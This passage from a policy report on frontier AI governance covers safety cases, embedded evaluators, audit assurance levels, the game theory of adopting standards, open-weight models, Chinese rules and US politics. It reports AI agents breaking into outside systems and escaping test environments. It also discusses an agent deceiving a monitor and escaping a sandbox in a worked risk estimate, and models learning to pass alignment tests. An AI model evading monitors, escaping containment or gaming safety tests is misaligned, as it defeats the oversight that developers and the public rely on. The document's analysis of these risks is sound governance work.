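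Other passages are weaker than they seem. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so the commitment requires nothing in a country without such standards. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards from open-weight models. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. Stanciuc also notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

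### Safety cases

An auditor can confirm that a company has a team, a committee and a set of controls without learning whether its models are safe. To judge whether they are, the auditor needs the company's reasons for believing it. A safety case sets these out as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

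The developer starts with a claim that is exact enough to be wrong, such as "our coding agent will break into an outside system less than once in ten years". It divides the claim into parts and gives evidence for each. In a made-up example, transcripts suggest that the agent makes about 20 attempts a year. In tests, a monitor stops 95% of attempts, and the sandbox, an isolated computer environment, blocks 95% of the rest. The expected number of break-ins is

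20 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.05 a year,

or one in 20 years, which is within the limit.

A reviewer can then challenge each step. For example, the calculation assumes that the sandbox blocks the attempts that the monitor misses as reliably as it blocks others. But an agent clever enough to deceive the monitor may also be better at escaping the sandbox. If the sandbox blocks only half of those attempts, the expected number of break-ins rises to 20 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years. The reviewer can find this problem without new data because the safety case states the assumption explicitly.

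The usual weakness of safety cases is that their writers want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire in flight, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the team that prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Safety cases therefore need critical readers who don't work for the developer and have enough access to test the evidence.

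### Embedded evaluators

An outside evaluator normally gets a finished model, a few weeks and whatever documents the developer provides. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes could read internal discussions, talk to staff and see which tests the company ran but didn't publish. They could also examine models that only staff use, and raise concerns before a training run.

The evaluators are also exposed to pressure. People who share an office with a team for a year may come to see its problems as the team does. Evaluators have to sign confidentiality agreements, and a company that dislikes their findings can decline to renew the arrangement unless a law or contract prevents it. They therefore need an advance agreement on what they can publish and who hears about serious disagreements. Under the accord, the board committee would be the obvious choice to hear them.

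### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much an auditor had to take on the company's word. This matters because two audits that reach the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust.

At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly draws conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-4, the top level, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Nobody can yet carry out audits at AAL-3 or AAL-4, which need further research.

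The paper defines frontier AI broadly, to include any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best, so audits would also cover some open-weight models. Under its proposal, auditors would assess four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would also examine how a company makes decisions, because a model can cause harm even if it is never sold.

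Brundage and colleagues add that an audit report should state the conditions under which it is valid, and should expire when those conditions no longer hold. A developer may change its model or safeguards within days of an audit. Automated monitoring would track the parts that change quickly, and auditors would return after a new release or a serious incident.

To keep auditors independent, the paper suggests that they disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between audit firms and developers. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The planned Standards Authority would also accredit auditors, but frontier developers are setting it up. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations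 that evaluate frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have both experience of auditing and an interest in more of it.

The accord's third layer could fall anywhere on this scale. A company could meet the deadline for having an external auditor by hiring a firm to read its documents and interview two managers, or by giving a team of specialists its training records and model internals. Outsiders could tell these audits apart if companies named the level of each one.

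Illinois has gone beyond promises with SB 315, which legally requires developers to be audited from 2028. That gives auditors time to hire and train people, and the audits that companies arrange under the accord could serve as practice. But a legal requirement doesn't by itself make an audit strict. If an auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own framework, a vague framework makes the audit easy to pass.

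### Whether it is too early for audits

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, one of the organisations most likely to check companies' voluntary commitments, but she doubts that such checks are what the field needs most. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, she says third parties can usefully verify commitments and audit compliance. But she argues that an auditor needs a definite claim to verify, and companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to confirm or disprove. No company's public claims cover all the important questions about that risk. Methods for measuring it are also unsettled, and a model that does well on alignment tests may just have learned in training how to do well on them.

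Suppose an auditor correctly reports that a developer ran all twelve alignment tests in its framework and that its model passed every one. If nobody knows whether a model that passes has a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to escape human control, the audit doesn't show whether the model is safe enough to release. The decision to release it still depends on somebody's judgement, which outsiders can't examine.

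Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Investigators would propose hypotheses about a model and look for creative ways to test them, as in other sciences. She expects three benefits. Developers would learn what their rivals do in enough detail to copy it, since social and legal barriers make it hard to share these details privately. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could help set standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less from choosing a friendly one. She thinks METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face came fairly close to this ideal. METR published its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

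Eight months before Cotra's post, Brundage and colleagues had already addressed its argument in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that transparency alone isn't enough, because many important details are legitimately secret and others need an expert to interpret them. Someone also has to check that a company hasn't left its worst results out of the evidence it publishes.

Also, many promises don't depend on unsettled science. An auditor could find out today whether automated graders saw a model's chain of thought during training, who can copy the weights, whether staff respected a waiting period, and whether the tested model is the one on sale. These facts matter, and companies get some of them wrong by accident, as OpenAI did with its graders.

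Cotra considers audits valuable and would probably accept most of this, so the disagreement is largely about what the few qualified people should do first. The case for auditing weight security and internal procedures now is strong. For loss of control, Cotra is right that investigation has to come first, because a standard needs a measure people have reason to trust. The assurance levels describe how sure an auditor is that the company has told the truth about its tests, but even an AAL-4 audit couldn't establish that those tests would detect a dangerous model.

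## Obstacles to wide adoption

Auditors and investigators can examine only the developers that give them access, and each developer has a reason to let its rivals go first. A company may want the whole industry to adopt a standard and still refuse to adopt it alone.

### The adoption dilemma

Suppose two companies are deciding whether to adopt a safety standard. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better.

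| | B adopts | B doesn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A doesn't adopt** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B adopts, A gets 3 by adopting and 4 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 1 by adopting and 2 by refusing. Whatever B does, A does better by refusing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore refuse and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both adopted.

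Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that refuses. If B adopts, A gets 3 by adopting and 4 − 2 = 2 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 1 by adopting and 2 − 2 = 0 by refusing. Both companies therefore adopt and get 3 each, and neither is penalized.

The penalty works only if the regulator catches more than half of the offenders, since a company gains 1 by refusing.

Developers face this choice again with every new model, which gives them some chance of cooperating without a regulator. Each could adopt for as long as the other does, and stop for good if the other stops. A company that cheats then gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, cheating doesn't pay as long as

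*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, or *d* ≥ 0.5.

If the other company takes two rounds to notice, *d* has to be at least 0.71. Cooperation is therefore easier when companies can quickly see what their rivals are doing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives this as a main reason for embedded evaluators, who would verify that each company was keeping to the agreed pace.

Cooperation is harder if a company thinks one big lead could decide the race, because it then has little reason to care about later rounds. Amodei says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. If he is right, more companies will probably come to believe that one big lead could decide the race.

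### What it costs to act alone

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which gives a rough idea of how much time safety measures can take. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would wait longer if necessary, even though Amodei, its CEO, says that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead and would put a company with a one-month lead about two weeks behind.

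These figures probably overstate the loss. Staff can prepare data and improve later stages of training while they wait, so the model's release may slip by less than six weeks. There is also no clear evidence that investors objected to the delay. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on the day of the announcement. But they had fallen the week before, and other news about the company came out that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

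A company that cared only about the payoffs in the table would not have delayed. Anthropic may have been able to delay because its models were at or near the top of the rankings and OpenAI had recently paused some of its own work. Amodei writes that a company in the lead can do more to move its rivals towards safer practices, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. If he is right, the company best placed to slow down alone also adds to the pressure on its rivals to keep going.

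Voluntary safety practices can also lapse. In September, Anthropic decided not to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes this as a first for a major model. The institute tested the next version of Claude, but Anthropic was not obliged to allow this.

A contract could make promises between rivals more reliable. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's models. A company that broke it could face a claim for damages, which would work like the penalty in the example. But the proposed agreement covers only models already on sale, so the tests would not reveal a problem with a model that only staff use.

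### Developers outside the agreements

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House Accord and the Paris declaration, and no Chinese developer signed either.

How much such gaps matter depends on what the outsiders do. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and a standard cuts this to 1% for those that follow it. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is:

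| Developers that follow the standard | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Nine out of ten | 18% |
| All ten | 10% |

If one of ten developers stays outside a standard, the remaining risk is nearly double what it would be if all ten joined, but the standard still removes most of the original risk. Incomplete coverage is therefore a poor reason to have no standard. It would be a better reason if the outsider became more reckless or took customers and staff from the other nine.

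Legislation is the best answer to the problem of developers that haven't signed safety agreements, because it applies without their consent. Australia's planned rules would apply to any frontier developer that wants to operate there, and the EU's AI Act already applies to companies that sell models in Europe. Such laws are less effective against a developer that keeps its most capable model for internal use in another country. This gap is serious because the 2026 break-ins happened before customers had access to the agents.

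### Open-weight models

A developer that lets people download a model's weights loses most of its control over the safeguards. Filters and monitors run on the developer's computers, so a user who runs the model elsewhere can leave them out. The model's refusal of dangerous requests is trained into its weights, but users can often undo it by training the model further on examples in which it complies. The developer can't see this happen or recall the copies.

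In the earlier example about biological weapons, safeguards cut the expected number of attacks from one every ten years to one every 1,000 years. If an equally capable open-weight model were available, everyone who wanted help could use it instead, and the expected number would return to one every ten years, however good the safeguards on closed models were.

Supporters of open weights can point to the delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones, which Mantell and Stewart put at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Software companies can use the closed models to find and fix flaws during that time. The delay is less useful against biological weapons, because nobody can send out a vaccine like a software update.

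Developers can test how dangerous further training makes a model before they publish its weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A standard could require every developer to run this test and publish the weights only if the altered model was safe enough. An auditor could check compliance fairly easily. The rule might eventually keep the most capable models closed, which would hurt independent researchers who rely on open weights to study a model's internals. It would also work only if nearly every capable developer followed it, because people anywhere could download a model from one that didn't.

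### Chinese developers

China has its own commitments and rules, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, with simulated attacks and alignment checks. An updated version in July 2025 also addressed the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". Five more companies signed it, so 22 have now signed at least one version.

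China's rules are stricter than US federal law in at least one respect. Since 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI capable of influencing opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A 2025 national standard, which is recommended but not compulsory, sets out detailed criteria for 31 kinds of risk. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese regulation mainly targets harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. For example, one requirement for passing the assessment is that a model uphold "core socialist values", which does not test whether it could help someone build a weapon.

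The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It has "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk and can lead to limits on a model's development or release. It has the same if-then structure as Anthropic's original policy. However, the document is only an example for developers to follow. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such frameworks compulsory, so they have a reason to emphasise how well the idea fits Chinese policy.

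Outsiders also can't tell how well Chinese companies keep their promises. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results. American companies often withhold results too, though the best of them publish far more.

Amodei argues that democratic countries must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and others use the same fear to oppose any slowdown. This fear is a stronger argument against long pauses than against safety tests, which take much less time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. American regulators would then have working rules to offer in a negotiation. The US and Chinese governments also have reasons to talk. China's official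 safety framework now lists preventing a loss of control among its principles, and the two countries have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. But any joint limit on training would require each side to verify what the other's developers are doing, which a hotline doesn't make possible.

### Smaller firms

Fixed testing costs burden small developers most, so some AI bills cover only companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that these thresholds spare them the burden. This may be because a large customer might demand the same audit from every supplier, including those the law exempts.

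A fixed threshold also penalises growth. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company that grows from $490 million to $510 million spends all of its extra revenue on compliance. It may prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger rival. Legislators could avoid this by phasing in the duties as a company grows.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a well-funded company can train a frontier model before it has anything to sell. Legislators could exempt small companies from paperwork but not from tests of their most capable models. A public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could run these tests and pay for them. Free testing software such as Inspect already saves small companies from writing their own, though they still need computing power and people who can interpret the results. Most small companies build products on larger developers' models, and could often rely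 on the developer's tests unless they had trained the model further.

### Politics in the United States

President Trump wants American AI to develop quickly and has encouraged the industry to police itself. He wrote that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, and told the United Nations that warnings about its safety were a "hoax". A new Justice Department task force will advise on laws and rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Yet the White House persuaded six companies to hire external auditors, so it seems to object less to safety practices than to making them compulsory.

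#### The dispute over state laws

Because Congress has passed no general AI safety law, states such as California and New York have written the binding rules. The administration has tried to stop these states from regulating AI. An executive order in December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on its view that state AI laws give way where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC, a privacy group, replies that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law.

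Zhang and colleagues agree that overriding these laws generally takes an act of Congress. But a lawsuit can have an effect before a court rules on it. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, which mainly concerned uses such as hiring, the state replaced it with a weaker one. EPIC says the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. Still, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning. In September, California's governor ordered a review of how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws.

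Members of Congress disagree about whether a federal law should be a ceiling or a floor for state rules. New York, for example, requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours. If a federal law allowed 15 days, a ceiling would cancel New York's deadline, and a floor would leave it in force. The original FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of existing safety standards. One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants to turn the ceiling into a floor. Anthropic takes a middle position in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, opposing an override of state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposal.

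The best argument for making federal law a ceiling on state rules is that 50 states could otherwise require 50 different tests, which would cost more and produce results nobody could compare. The best argument for making it a floor is that a weak federal law would otherwise override stronger state laws. Congress could partly satisfy both sides by setting a common test method and letting states set stricter pass marks. Someone would still have to decide which laws count as stricter, since a state might require faster reports but for fewer kinds of incident.

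#### What the November elections may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so an AI safety law would need support from at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed it, an override would need two thirds of the votes in each house. With everyone present and all Democrats in favour, that would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

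Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate committee responsible, wants enforceable safety standards developed by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Her plan would give company research a direct route into law, because NIST would need test methods and developers have many of them. But Democrats disagree about which AI rules they want. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says their proposals range from NIST standards to a federal charter like a bank's, and some members want to pause advanced AI.

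Public opinion favors regulation. In a September poll cited by WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But general support for stronger rules still leaves legislators to decide which rules to write, and comprehensive legislation may remain out of reach without a major AI incident, according to The National Law Review.

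Investigations are more likely in the short term. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. From January, they will be able to back such requests with subpoenas. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, so states may well act before Congress.

### The case against common standards

Mark Zuckerberg thinks developers already have good reasons to make their models safe, because customers won't want agents that don't do what they ask, and a company faces liability if its system causes harm. He expects trust and alignment to become the most important differences between models (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). His example is Meta's Muse, which the company delayed for several months to work on safety and security without asking its rivals to wait.

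In terms of the payoff table, Zuckerberg is saying that customers reward a company that adopts. If that reward were worth 2, each company would adopt regardless of what the other did, as with the penalty. Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on the same kind of pressure from customers and recruits. Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree mainly about whether that pressure is strong enough.

The commercial incentive to adopt safety measures is probably strongest for faults that customers can see. A company will lose customers if its agent deletes their files, but an agent that helps a customer attack somebody else's computers is doing what the customer asked. Liability makes companies pay for some harm to others, though a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $300 billion of damage, the expected damage is $3 billion, but the company can expect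 to pay only $1 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard would cost less than the expected damage.

Experience so far also suggests that these incentives aren't enough. Fladgate lists Meta among the four developers that confirmed in September that models had escaped their test environments. All four had customers to lose and could face lawsuits.

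Zuckerberg objects to a coordinated slowdown, but he calls the use of independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wants more of them. He could consistently support a common testing standard while opposing a limit on training.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia goes further and opposes new laws as well. He says a company should pause if its product isn't safe and otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Huang rejects the idea that companies must choose between speed and safety. Sometimes they don't have to, since better testing software can help with both. But his rule leaves each company to judge the safety of its own product while its competitors move as fast as they can. Amodei answers the case for speed by saying that companies use perhaps only 5–10% of what existing AI could do for them, so customers would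 still have plenty to gain during a slowdown.

Other critics distrust the companies that are asking for rules. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so quickly, and that the government could use existing laws instead. A company's motives, the risk of regulatory capture and the risk of agreements that restrict competition are all good reasons to check its proposals carefully, but they don't settle whether a proposed test works. Existing laws on fraud, hacking and negligence mostly apply after the harm, so they can't easily replace a check before training or release.

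Some campaigners object that standards would do too little. A new group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, partly to give Congress time to write good laws. If nobody knows how to control a superhuman system, a standard could do harm by making the development of one look properly supervised. This objection is reasonable against a standard that only requires paperwork, but weaker against one that stops training when a developer can't show that it can monitor its model.

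### Which obstacles could be removed

The obstacles are ranked here from easiest to hardest to remove through research, law or agreement.

| Obstacle | Better research | Law | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs for smaller firms | Cheaper tests | Phased duties and publicly funded tests | Shared tools |
| Developers outside the agreements | Little effect | Can cover every company that sells in a country | Works only if they sign |
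| Rivalry between American developers | Quicker detection of cheating | A penalty larger than the gain from refusing | Possible, but fragile |
| Politics in Washington | Clearer evidence may persuade some opponents | Needs 60 Senate votes and perhaps a veto override | A deal between the parties |
| Chinese developers | Ways to verify compliance | Mostly limited to models they sell abroad | Needs both governments |
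| Open-weight models | Safeguards that survive further training | Tests before publication | Needs nearly every capable developer |

Of these obstacles, the costs for smaller firms are the one that research alone could reduce most. An interpretability requirement would also need better science, but even a perfect method wouldn't give a company a reason to adopt it before its rivals do.

Law could do the most to address outsiders and rivalry, so progress on both depends on the political obstacle listed below them in the table. That obstacle is also the most likely to change quickly, through a serious accident or an election. Meanwhile, California and New York could bind most of the leading American developers, provided Congress doesn't limit how strict state laws can be.

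Chinese developers rank lower because no American or European law can control what they do in China, and neither government is likely to accept limits it can't verify. Open-weight models come last because nobody can undo a mistake once people have downloaded the weights, whereas a government can change a weak law and a company can withdraw a faulty model from sale.
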